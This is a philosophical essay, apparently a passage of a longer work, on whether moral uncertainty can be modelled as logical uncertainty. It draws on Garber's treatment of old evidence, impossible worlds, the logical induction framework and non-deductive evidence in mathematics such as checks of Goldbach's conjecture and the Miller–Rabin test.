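The fixed-computation view removes this freedom. Suppose "wrong" names A, and x is a complete description of someone eating an octopus. "Eating octopus is wrong" then means "A outputs 'wrong' on input x", which is the same kind of claim as "Trial division finds a factor of 8,051". If A stops with an answer, a record of its steps amounts to a proof of that answer from the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the answer is "permissible", the same axioms prove that A doesn't output "wrong". Someone who is certain of the axioms must therefore have a credence of 1 or 0, so Ingrid's 0.6 is incoherent.

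This does not constrain her credences about reference, because no theorem of arithmetic settles what an English word names. She gave 0.7 to "wrong" naming A and 0.3 to its naming B. But if both computations give answers, her credence in each answer must be 0 or 1. Her total credence that eating octopus is wrong therefore cannot be the 0.48 she reached by averaging. It must be 0 if neither answer is against it, 0.3 if only B's is, 0.7 if only A's is, and 1 if both are.

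The argument also works only if A halts. The axioms of arithmetic aren't always enough to prove that a program will run forever, so if A never halted, "A outputs 'wrong' on x" might be false without being refutable from the axioms. A coherent person could then have a credence in it between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky's computation includes responses to an open-ended set of arguments, and nobody has shown that it would halt.

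Ingrid's claim must also identify A by its steps. If she can describe A only as "whatever computation my brain carries out when I make moral judgments", then its output depends partly on her brain, which could have been different. The axioms allow uncertainty about that output, as they do about the sealed device with the coloured lights. Since nobody can write A down, a defender of the view could say that all actual moral uncertainty is partly of this kind. But then moral uncertainty is also partly empirical, and less like uncertainty about 8,051 than it first appeared.

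Comparing moral claims to mathematical ones explains how someone can know all the facts about octopuses and still be unsure whether eating them is wrong. But the comparison also implies that this uncertainty violates the laws of probability. Anyone who wants to keep the explanation therefore needs a theory of credence that doesn't assume logical omniscience.

### Relaxing the idea of possibility

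Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same issue of the journal, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He pointed out that the problem about pi arises for logical consequence in general, as well as for particular mathematical truths. His remedy is to replace logical possibility with a personal kind. Roughly, a claim is possible for someone if they don't know it to be false. A contestant who has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors of 8,051 doesn't yet know that it is composite, so it is still possible for them that the number is prime, and they may give that a credence of 0.4. Once they divide by 83 and find no remainder, they know the number isn't prime and that credence is no longer allowed.

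Making coherence relative to what a person knows about logic describes the contestant's situation well, but Garber objects that it sacrifices much of the mathematical structure that made probability theory useful and relies on the concept of knowledge, which philosophers have found hard to explain. The standard also becomes easier to meet the less logic a person knows, because their probabilities have to agree with fewer known logical facts.

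Garber's own proposal grew out of a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often support a new theory with evidence that everyone already has. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But if Einstein was already certain of the evidence, his credence in it was 1, and conditioning on it could not have raised his credence in the theory.

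Garber concludes that Einstein became more confident in the theory because he discovered that it implied the peculiarity. A logically omniscient scientist would have seen all the theory's implications as soon as it was stated, leaving none to discover. So the assumption of omniscience, which Bayesians had tolerated as a harmless simplification, prevents them from describing how people learn about the physical world.

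He first considers letting people repair their credences after each logical discovery. On learning that p entails q, they become certain of q given p and adjust their other credences until the whole set is coherent again. This gives too little guidance. If Ingrid learns that a principle she finds attractive implies that eating octopus is wrong, she could restore coherence by becoming either more confident that it is wrong or less confident of the principle. The method also doesn't help in Einstein's case. He was already certain of the evidence, and therefore certain of it given the theory, so his credences needed no repair.

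The alternative is to treat "h entails e" as a single unanalysed sentence with its own credence. Garber compares the usual picture of Bayesian reasoning to a scientific robot that can express every hypothesis in one perfect language. He prefers to think of Bayesian reasoning as a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences relevant to the problem. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of marking those sentences true or false. Since "h entails e" is false in some of these states, a person can have a credence of less than 1 in it without accepting bets that together lose in every state.

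Garber adds one condition to give the sentence "h entails e" some of its proper meaning: anyone who is certain both of h and that h entails e must also be certain of e. He proves that a person can meet this condition and still be uncertain about entailments. In his example, a person is certain of e and has a credence of 0.4 in h, 0.4 in "h entails e" and 0.3 in both. When the person discovers the entailment, their credence in h rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75.

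Moral philosophers often reason in this way. Someone who has always been certain that slavery is wrong may become more confident of a general principle after noticing that it implies that slavery is wrong. Their old conviction supports the principle because they have only just learned of the implication.

### One claim in two repairs

Garber's method can handle Ingrid's claim that A condemns eating octopus. Suppose she suspects that the verdict depends largely on whether A treats the months of life that an octopus loses as a serious loss to the animal. That too is a mathematical question about A, and she has not worked it out. She enters both claims into the calculator and divides her credence among the four combinations:

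| | A treats the lost months as a serious loss | A does not |
|---|---|---|
| A condemns eating octopus | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| A permits eating octopus | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Her credence that A condemns eating octopus is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. If she works out that A treats the lost months as a serious loss, she rules out the right-hand column and her credence rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. If she works out that it doesn't, her credence falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3. Either way, she updates on a mathematical fact by ordinary conditioning, and her credences obey the axioms throughout. But at most one of the four combinations was possible. A bookmaker who had run A could take money from her every time, and she is coherent only because the calculator contains nothing that would show this.

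The method's drawback is that the calculator doesn't use the meanings of the sentences. Garber's condition doesn't guarantee that "entails" behaves like entailment. Ingrid could be certain that one principle entails a second and that the second entails a third, yet doubt that the first entails the third, without violating any of his rules. Adding rules to prevent this would bring "entails" closer to its intended meaning, but each new rule would require her to recognize more logical truths.

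Philosophers also dispute whether Garber's method solves the problem of old evidence, for which he designed it. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that the method has serious internal difficulties, cannot solve the problem, and is unnecessary because a classical Bayesian solution exists. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, proposed versions in which the theory need only explain the evidence, not entail it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* finds these versions either unsound or poorly motivated. Ingrid does not need a complete account of Einstein's reasoning, since she only wants to be uncertain about a calculation. But if Howson is right about the internal difficulties, they could affect her too.

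The second repair keeps all of Ingrid's sentences and enlarges the set of worlds. In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka defended "impossible possible worlds", which look possible to a limited thinker but contain a hidden contradiction. On this approach, Ingrid's 0.6 means that she gives 60% of her credence to worlds in which A condemns eating octopus and the rest to worlds in which A permits it. At least one of the two groups consists entirely of impossible worlds, but she can't tell which. When she finds out how A treats the lost months, she discards the worlds in which A treats them differently. With the numbers in the table, her credence rises to 0.9, as before.

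It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If any collection of sentences counts as a world, then in some worlds "A condemns eating octopus and A condemns eating squid" will be true but "A condemns eating octopus" will be false. Ingrid could then be more confident of both claims together than of the first alone, which is clearly a mistake. Requiring every world to respect each simple inference would exclude such worlds, but it would also make Ingrid logically omniscient again. Running A takes very many steps, but each step is simple, so A would give the right answer in any world that respected them all. Any world in which A gives the wrong answer must therefore contain an elementary mistake, and to admit such worlds we have to suppose that the mistake is in a part of the computation that Ingrid hasn't examined.

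Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper on assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements starts from the reasoner's limits. On his account, a person with limited deductive ability considers a limited set of sentences and keeps her credences in them coherent with respect to the inferences she can make. This would rule out Ingrid's blunder about octopus and squid, because the inference is easy, but would allow uncertainty about the output of a long computation. However, her credences then depend on context. Considering new sentences can change what coherence requires of the old ones, so there may be no single number that is her credence in the claim. Logical inductors, algorithms that revise their credences in mathematical claims as they compute, are a more recent attempt at the same problem.

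### Does ideal rationality require certainty?

Some philosophers would say that these repairs describe human limitations without changing the standard of rationality. In "Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience" (2015), Declan Smithies argues that ideal rationality requires certainty about every logical truth. On his account, the logical facts themselves justify believing a logical truth, so everybody has that justification, even people who have never considered the matter. Experience and training affect only whether people can use it. When we call an ordinary person reasonable despite their ignorance of logic, we are making allowance for human limitations.

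If the fixed-computation view is correct, this applies to Ingrid. She already has conclusive justification for the right answer about A and octopuses, and her credence of 0.6 falls short of the ideal, though it may be as good as anyone could expect of her. An obvious objection is that she could reach the ideal credence by tossing a coin. If A's output is that eating octopus is wrong, and she became certain of this because of a coin toss, she would have the same credence as an ideal thinker but be less reasonable than before. Smithies can reply that the coin-tosser has a justification for her belief but doesn't hold the belief because of it. But Smithies would then be conceding that matching the ideal thinker's credence is no improvement for someone who can't follow the ideal thinker's reasoning.

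In "Rationality's Fixed Point", also from 2015, Michael Titelbaum defends the related claim that a mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality, however much misleading evidence supports the mistake. This applies to the morality of eating octopus only if moral requirements are requirements of rationality, as Kant believed. If they are, and eating octopus is permissible, Ingrid could not rationally believe it wrong even if every teacher she had ever trusted told her it was. But Titelbaum's thesis concerns outright beliefs, and someone who is 60% confident that an act is wrong may not outright believe that it is.

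By contrast, Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring, in "Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents", want the laws of probability to constrain people only as far as they can infer things with the cognitive resources they have. By this standard, Ingrid's 0.6 may be fine. She would be at fault if she also had a credence of 0.6 that A permits eating octopus, because anyone can see that the two should not add up to more than 1, or if she could easily find a two-step argument that settled the question. It is less clear what to say if the argument would take her an afternoon to find but a cleverer friend only a minute. The friend's credence of 0.6 would then be irrational and Ingrid's would not, although both have the same evidence.

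The disagreement is sharper when a mathematician has correctly proved a theorem but becomes less confident of it because an expert doubts her proof. Most people would call this sensible. Smithies has to say that she has moved away from the credence that the facts support, and that the expert's remark has only interfered with her ability to respond to those facts. Skipper and Bjerring's approach handles such cases more easily, because checking a proof requires the abilities that the expert has questioned.

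Realists who think fundamental moral truths are necessary but not logical truths may still have to accept that an ideal thinker would be certain of them. This depends on why ideal thinkers are supposed to be certain of logic. If the reason is that they can establish logical truths by thought alone, and people can also know moral principles by thought alone, then an ideal thinker should be certain of moral principles too.

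Most writers on moral uncertainty cannot have the ideal standard in mind. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their theory should use the credences people actually have or the credences they ought to have. If people ought to have the credences of an ideal thinker, and that thinker is certain of every moral truth, then those credences are all 0 or 1 and the theory has no uncertainty to address. The credences people ought to have must therefore be those that are reasonable for someone with their limitations. Smithies could accept this as an account of ordinary evaluation. Both sides would also tell Ingrid to keep thinking, so their disagreement is about whether she has already made an error by being unsure.

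### What 0.6 could measure

A credence of 0.6 in a necessarily true or necessarily false claim is neither a physical chance nor the share of genuinely possible worlds in which the claim is true, since that share is 1 or 0. A betting price can measure credence in a claim about a digit of pi, because somebody can compute the digit and pay the winner. But suppose Ingrid would pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if eating octopus is wrong. Nobody could settle that bet, and if she doubted that she would ever be paid, her price would reflect that doubt as well as her moral opinion.

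Another proposal is that a person's credences should match their success rate, so that about six in ten of the mathematical claims to which they give a credence of 0.6 are true. Anyone can test this by judging claims about large numbers and checking them with a computer. The fixed-computation view implies that every moral question for which A outputs a verdict also has a right answer, so Ingrid has a success rate too, but she has no list of A's answers to check hers against. She might compare her present opinions with those she holds after another year of thought, but this would test only whether she can predict how her own opinions develop.

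A more modest reading, and I think one closer to how people use such numbers, is that 0.6 describes how far an inquiry has got. Ingrid gives somewhat more weight to the answers on which eating octopus is wrong than to the others she can't yet exclude. The number commits her to assigning 0.4 to the denial and at least 0.6 to anything she can see follows from the claim, and to moving to 0.9 if she becomes convinced about the lost months. Unlike the contestant's 0.4 for 8,051, her 0.6 isn't based on a known frequency. To find one, she would need to know what proportion of acts resembling this one A condemns, and she is still trying to find out which resemblances matter.

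## Logical induction, and what a moral version would need

Under standard probability theory, Ingrid's credence about computation A is flawed if a bookmaker who had run A could exploit it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues require only that nobody with an efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from a reasoner while risking a limited amount. They prove that a computer program can meet this weaker standard, and that any program that meets it will have sensible credences about mathematics in many other respects. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents their theory as one way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

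If moral uncertainty is logical uncertainty, the theory should also apply to Ingrid's reasoning about octopuses.

### Sentences as shares

A reasoner's credences can be represented as prices in a market where people trade shares in sentences. A share is worth £1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 60p for "A condemns eating octopus" represents a credence of 0.6.

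The reasoner gets information from a deductive process, which is a program that publishes sentences day by day and never withdraws one. In the standard case it publishes theorems of Peano arithmetic. By day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database.

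A trader is a program that takes the date and all prices so far, including today's, and places orders. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with prices.

Traders will often hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled. To value these holdings, we consider every "world" that is still open. A world marks each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it marks as true everything the deductive process has published so far. This gives the exact criterion:

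- A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all the worlds open on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.
- A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

By this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but can't prove either one separately. A trader buys ten shares in the first at 20p and ten in the second at 30p, which costs £5. Once the process publishes that at least one is true, the shares are together worth at least £10 in every open world, so the trader is at least £5 ahead, even though the axioms never settle which sentence is true.

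### Nine claims in ten

Suppose a new claim about the output of some long calculation appears each day. Nine in ten of these claims are true, but the market prices each one at 70p. A trader who buys one share in each of the first 1,000 claims pays £700. About 900 of the shares end up worth £1, so the trader gains about £200, or 20p a share. After a million claims the gain would be about £200,000, and it would keep growing without limit.

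This trader might still not exploit the market, because exploitation also requires limited possible losses. The calculations may take years, so on the day of the thousandth purchase, perhaps only ten claims have been settled. There may then be an open world in which the other 990 are false and the trader has lost almost £700. The possible loss keeps growing as the trader keeps buying.

The proof in *Logical Induction* avoids this by letting the trader hold at most one unsettled share in total. The trader waits for the process to settle old claims before it buys into new ones. It buys far fewer shares this way, but it still makes about 20p on each, and it can never lose more than £1 on its unsettled holdings. Its gains therefore grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the market cannot go on charging 70p.

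The price should not always move to 90p, however. If every tenth claim is the false one, a trader could skip those and buy the rest, so the prices would have to approach £1 for the true claims and nothing for the false ones. Under the theorem, the price of each new claim on the day it appears approaches 90p when no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless series of claims that are true more or less often than nine times in ten. This is why a logical inductor eventually gives about a 10% probability to a very remote digit of pi being a 7, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digit.

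### How to build one

The algorithm pits a market maker against a combination of all the efficient traders. On day n it does the following:

1. It adds one more trader to its list, in an order that eventually reaches every efficiently computable trader.
2. It makes a version of each trader with a budget of £1, another with a budget of £2, and so on, and scales down any order that could exceed the budget in a world that is still open.
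3. It adds all these versions together, giving the kth trader with a budget of £b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than £2.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most £1/2ⁿ from that day's orders, whichever sentences are true.

The combined trader can gain at most 50p on the first day, 25p on the second and so on, which adds up to less than £1. If some efficient trader could exploit these prices, a version of it with a large enough budget could too. The combined trader includes a fixed fraction of that version's orders, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is unlimited. But the combined trader never makes more than £1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

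It is not obvious that the search in step 4 will succeed, because the orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders. Consider the sentence "Today's price for this sentence is below 50p." If a trader bought whenever the price was below 50p and sold whenever it was 50p or more, no price would stop it trading. Traders therefore have to change their orders smoothly as the price changes. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, extends this reasoning to many sentences at once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly uses a fixed point to prove that there can be an oracle which correctly answers questions about a predictor, even though the predictor depends on its answers.

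### What a logical inductor learns

The price of every sentence eventually settles, because if it kept moving from below 40p to above 60p and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices also obey the probability axioms, with theorems priced at £1 and disprovable sentences at £0. So a logical inductor is logically omniscient in the limit, but not on any particular day.

Reaching the right prices in the limit is easy, since a program could price everything at zero and raise a theorem's price to £1 when someone proves it. Logical inductors can also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems whose proofs are very long. From some day onwards, the price of the nth theorem on day n is close to £1, even if the deductive process won't publish that theorem for another million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare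 this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

The inductor also learns relations between claims. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor may be unable to predict the output for a given input. But it learns to give the three possibilities prices that add up to about £1 well before the program finishes.

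A logical inductor also has limited trust in itself, which Löb's theorem does not rule out because prices do not have to be all or nothing. Over time, the inductor's price for a claim comes to match the price it expects to give later. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later price the claim above 95p, it already prices the claim at 95p or more. If Ingrid reasoned like this and expected a year of reflection to leave her 95% sure that eating octopus is wrong, she would be about 95% sure now. The inductor can also price sentences that refer to their own prices. For "The price of this sentence on day n will be below 80p", the price approaches 80p so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 80p.

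If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between zero and £1. If the price instead sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50p, another at 25p, another at 12.5p and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than £1 in total. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always an open world in which each share is worth £1. The trader would therefore exploit the market without ever receiving a payment.

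The theorems give only a lower and an upper bound on where such a price settles, and both depend on the length of the sentence's shortest description. The algorithm's prices also depend on the arbitrary order in which it lists the traders. We can therefore expect two logical inductors to disagree permanently about some undecidable sentences, and the criterion gives no reason to favour either.

Confirming examples do not remove this doubt. Suppose that every whole number has some property, and that the axioms prove this for each number separately but do not prove the general claim. The price of the general claim will stay below £1 no matter how many examples the process publishes. Some logicians have wanted reasoners to approach certainty in such cases, but no computable method can do that for every such claim and also be coherent in the limit.

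The most serious limitation is that none of these results applies to a given day. A logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to zero on day 23, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. So a reasoner who held Ingrid's opinions for fifty years and then switched to the algorithm would be a logical inductor, whatever Ingrid thought about octopuses. There is also no computable rule for how long a provable sentence's price will take to get within, for example, 1p of £1. Such a rule would let a computer decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for axioms as strong as those of arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for different tasks.

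The algorithm also does not select which computations to run, so it cannot help Savage's gambler decide whether computing a digit of pi is worth the effort. Its inventors do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to idealized theories of scientific prediction that nobody can run but that have still suggested useful methods.

### If someone wrote A down

Suppose a philosopher wrote A as a program that reaches a verdict on every case. Logical induction would then apply to it directly. The language of arithmetic can describe any program and its inputs, so it can express "A condemns eating octopus". The deductive process would run A on more and more cases for more and more steps, and publish its verdicts along with the theorems of arithmetic. A bet on whether A condemns eating octopus would be settled once the process published that verdict.

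Suppose also that A takes a second to judge the first case, a year to judge the hundredth and far longer to judge the thousandth. A quick rule of thumb, such as "Condemn any act that causes great pain for a trivial benefit", might pick out a series of cases that A always condemns. If the series never ended, a logical inductor would eventually price A's condemnation of each new case near £1 on the day it came up, long before A finished. It would come to rely on the rule of thumb as Hardy relied on Ramanujan. Its prices for "A condemns this" and "A permits this" would also come to total about £1 while A was still running.

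If A never finished with the octopus case, and the axioms could not prove this, the price of "A eventually gives a verdict" would stay strictly between zero and £1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "A gives a verdict within f(n) steps" would approach zero.

Reference uncertainty would remain even if both A and B were written down. We could add "'Wrong' names A" to the language as a new sentence, and have the process publish that "wrong" names either A or B but not both, and that eating octopus is wrong exactly when the computation named by "wrong" condemns it. If A condemned eating octopus and B permitted it, a logical inductor's prices for "Eating octopus is wrong" and "'Wrong' names A" would converge to the same value, but arithmetic does not determine whether that value should be Ingrid's 0.7 or 0.3.

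It could still reason well under either assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. Ingrid could therefore investigate what would be wrong if "wrong" named A without first deciding that it does.

### When nobody has written it down

In reality nobody has written A down, so we have to find something else to do the work of each part.

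The language is the easiest part to replace. The algorithm would work the same way if sentences were numbered items and the deductive process published statements like "Number 8,517 is false". We could add "Eating octopus is wrong" as an unanalyzed sentence, as Garber did with "h entails e", but the deductive process would then have to supply everything that connects the sentence with octopuses, pain or wrongness.

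A logical inductor exists for any program that publishes a growing list of sentences, even if they are not theorems. The program could, for example, publish Ingrid's firm moral judgments as she makes them.

However, people change their minds, as Yudkowsky's pebble sorters did when they eventually gave up their heaps of 91, but a deductive process can never retract a sentence. Suppose it publishes "Eating octopus is permissible" when Ingrid is twenty and "Eating octopus is not permissible" when she is forty. No world can make both sentences true, so from then on there are no open worlds in which to value a trader's holdings, and no trader can make unlimited gains. Every possible set of prices then counts as a logical inductor, so a single change of mind makes the criterion useless.

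One way around this is to publish dated reports, such as "On 7 March, Ingrid judged that eating octopus is wrong". Such a report stays true even if she later changes her mind. But the market would then reward traders for predicting Ingrid's judgments, which is the same mistake as the calculator that works out what its own output will be. If she took Yudkowsky's pill and came to approve of killing, traders who had bet on her approval would profit.

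Yudkowsky would probably want the process to publish what Ingrid would conclude after hearing all the arguments. That fits his account, but it would require a program that produces those conclusions, and having that program would be close to having A written down.

We could instead publish the consequences of moral principles that hardly anyone disputes. Ross's principles might work, and if they are true, the process will never have to withdraw them. But they do not settle what to do when they conflict, so most of the questions that trouble people would be undecidable. One inductor might settle on a price of 60p for "Eating octopus is wrong" and another on 30p, partly because their programmers listed the traders in different orders, so Ingrid could hardly treat either price as advice.

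A moral inductor could still enforce consistency, because traders can profit from inconsistent prices without any bet paying out. If Ingrid priced both "Eating octopus is wrong" and "Eating octopus is permissible" at 60p, a trader could sell her one share of each for £1.20 and owe at most £1. Many moral arguments resemble this trade. For example, someone who is sure that eating dogs is wrong but thinks eating pigs is probably fine may be told that there is no relevant difference between the two. The person arguing this does not need to know whether eating either animal is wrong. In the market, however, the trade is safe only if the process has published "If eating dogs is wrong, so is eating pigs", and whether there is a relevant difference between them is itself a moral question.

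Accuracy is harder to get than consistency. The trader who bought claims at 70p corrected the market only because the process kept settling those claims. Suppose one person prices "Eating octopus is wrong" at 90p and its denial at 10p, and another does the reverse. If the process never settles the matter, both could stay consistent forever, and no trader could profit from whichever of them is mistaken.

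More time would not rule out many moral theories either. Even in the limit, a logical inductor gives positive credence to every theory whose sentences a program could list and that is consistent with what the process publishes. MacAskill and colleagues also divide credence among moral theories, but they would presumably hope that a few centuries of philosophy could rule some out for reasons other than contradiction.

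### Rewards in place of proofs

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory of choice for agents who learn from rewards and are not logically omniscient. They point out that assuming omniscience leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as when other players in a game predict what it will do. Roughly, they require an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

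Suppose that each day someone offers you a choice between 40p and a ticket that pays £1 if a new, remote digit of pi is even. One hypothesis predicts that the tickets will pay an average of about 50p a day, and another predicts 90p. If even and odd digits are equally common and nobody can predict them, only the first will be right. You could learn to take the tickets without seeing a proof about any digit, although somebody has to compute the digits to pay you.

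This looks more like moral life than a database of theorems does, since people learn from how their choices turn out. But the theory needs a reward, and it is hard to find one that measures whether an act was right. Enjoyment doesn't measure this, because octopus might be delicious whether or not it is wrong to eat it. Wentworth and Lorell had a similar difficulty with the sadist's pleasure. If the reward is Ingrid's approval, the agent will learn what she approves of, and the pill would change what it learns. If the reward is A's verdict, someone has to run A first.

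The requirement to keep testing is also much more troubling in ethics than in mathematics, because a mathematician can try out a bad conjecture without hurting anyone. If testing a hypothesis means acting on it, a moral agent of this kind would have to keep testing hypotheses that predict great rewards from cruelty, though it could do so less and less often. People usually test such ideas in imagination, but the only result of an imagined act is the person's own reaction to it, which brings back the problem of learning from Ingrid's judgments.

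Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they interact. Folk theorems in game theory typically show that many patterns of behaviour can be stable, some much better for everyone than others. If moral learners were like these agents, the members of a community might settle into customs that everyone was rewarded for keeping, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the customs were right.

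### Norms without a perfect score

Abram Demski, who helped develop the theory of bounded inductive rationality, has also written about how a machine could learn what people mean by "should". In *Learning Normativity*, he uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour. He thinks norms come from a complicated negotiation between people, so we should not assume that they result from maximizing some set of values. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal for the Alignment Forum, distinguishes it from value learning, in which a system tries to work out what people value, and from imitation learning, in which it copies what people do. For example, a system that copied everything people write would copy their spelling mistakes, and it would be odd to explain the correct spelling of "yacht" as the one that best satisfies anyone's values.

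*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* begins with a related problem in AI. Engineers train a system to minimize a loss function, which measures how badly the system is doing. No available loss function is perfect, and a system that optimizes an imperfect one very hard will magnify the function's faults. The usual response is to make the system uncertain about what people value and let it learn more.

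Logical induction treats whatever its deductive process publishes as true from then on, which gives the process an authority that an imperfect loss function lacks. This is reasonable for machine-checked proofs, but parents, philosophers, religious texts and a person's own strongest convictions can all be wrong about ethics. A moral inductor would need to learn both from these sources and how far to trust each one. The process could publish only what each source said and leave the inductor to estimate each source's reliability, as a historian does with witnesses. But a historian can sometimes check a witness against a document or a ruin, while Ingrid can check her parents' moral opinions only against other moral opinions, so how reliable she finds them will depend on which opinions she trusted to begin with.

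Demski's account of norms also fits poorly with the idea of a computation that each person already carries. If correct behaviour is the result of negotiation, it might depend on agreements that nobody has made yet, in which case examining Ingrid's brain would not be enough to reveal it. The idea that negotiation determines correct behaviour is plausible for spelling and queueing but less so for slavery, which many societies accepted under norms negotiated without the slaves. Someone who says those norms were wrong could mean that a fairer negotiation would have rejected them, but then they need to know what makes a negotiation fair.

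## Evidence short of proof in mathematics and in ethics

Nobody has proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mathematicians are confident that it is true. Christian Goldbach proposed it in a letter to Leonhard Euler in 1742. Small cases are easy to confirm, such as 8 = 3 + 5 and 100 = 3 + 97. In 1922 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote that there was "no reasonable doubt" about it. They had non-deductive evidence, which supports a claim without proving it. Ingrid will probably never have a proof about octopuses, so she might hope for evidence of this kind.

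### Checking cases

Alan Baker's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the checking of Goldbach's conjecture from Euler, who reached 1,000, to modern computers. By April 2012, Tomás Oliveira e Silva and his collaborators had tested every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, using about 782 years of processor time, according to their project's website, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. For each number, their program subtracted one small prime after another until the remainder was also prime, and it never needed a prime larger than 9,781. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi published the result in 2014 as *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*. According to Llorente-Saguer's *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026), 4 × 10¹⁸ is still the peer-reviewed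 record.

The logician Gottlob Frege doubted that checking individual cases is good evidence for a claim about all numbers. We can generalize from the swans we have seen because one place or time is much like another, but numbers differ from each other in many ways. Every number that anyone could check is also small compared with almost all the rest. In 1919 George Pólya considered the claim that, for any number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors. The claim held for the first 1,500 cases, and Baker (2024) asks whether it was rational to take them as support. The claim is false, and its first counterexample is 906,150,257.

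Baker thinks that small numbers are a biased sample but that the bias can strengthen the evidence for a conjecture. There are only two ways to write 10 as the sum of two primes but 5,402 ways to write 1,000,000, so if Goldbach's conjecture failed anywhere, we would expect it to fail among the small numbers. He argues that counterexamples to other conjectures also tend to turn up early, because small numbers are more often boundary cases.

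### A test that can be wrong

The Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is almost certainly prime without proving it. To test 8,051, we pick a smaller number at random, such as 2, and raise it to the power 4,025, which is half of 8,050. Then we divide by 8,051 and look at the remainder. If 8,051 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 8,050. It is 460, so 8,051 is composite, although the test doesn't tell us its factors. (If half of the number below the one we are testing is even, the test involves a few more steps.)

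A number that fails the test is certainly composite. A composite number can still pass, but for at most one in four of the numbers we could pick to test it with. So the chance that a composite number passes twenty rounds, with a new random pick each time, is less than one in a trillion.

The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how rare primes are. Only about one in 115 odd numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so before any testing the odds are 114 to 1 against such a number being prime. Passing one round improves the odds at least fourfold, to about 28 to 1 against. After twenty rounds they are nearly ten billion to one in favour. Llorente-Saguer adds that every composite below 2⁶⁴ fails the test for at least one of a particular set of twelve picks, so a number in this range that passes with all twelve is proven prime.

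Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, counts the Miller–Rabin primality test as a reliable way to find out whether a mathematical claim is true. But mathematicians generally don't accept such tests as a substitute for proof. Don Fallis argued that this is unreasonable, because some proofs that mathematicians accept share every fault they find in probabilistic evidence. For example, published proofs often have gaps, some of which nobody has ever filled. A very long proof also probably has more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing a mistake.

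Kenny Easwaran replied that acceptable proofs have a property he calls transferability, which probabilistic proofs lack. Roughly, an expert can be convinced by reading the steps of a transferable proof, without having to trust its author. Someone who reads a list of twenty picks for which a number passed the test has to trust that the author chose them at random and didn't leave out a failure. Baker suggests that mathematicians are also dissatisfied because the test doesn't explain why its result is true.

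Moral intuitions, meaning judgements that come without conscious reasoning, do not transfer well between people either. If Ingrid simply feels sure that eating octopus is wrong, her friend has to decide how far to trust her. If Ingrid can argue for it from premises her friend already accepts, the friend can judge the argument without trusting her.

### Pólya's pattern

Mathematicians also have a heuristic argument for Goldbach's conjecture, one that relies on an unproved simplification. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a known rate. If we pretend that they are otherwise scattered at random, we can estimate how many pairs of them add up to a given even number. Hardy and Littlewood worked out such a formula, and a refined version predicts about 5,392 pairs for 1,000,000, very close to the true figure. For numbers just beyond those already checked, it predicts more than a quadrillion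 pairs. If primes were random, it would be extremely unlikely for such a number to have no pairs, but they are not random, so the argument is not a proof.

In *New Experimental Results Concerning the Goldbach Conjecture*, Deshouillers, te Riele and Saouter used a heuristic model to predict how much work checking the conjecture would take. The prediction was accurate, and they counted this as further evidence for the conjecture.

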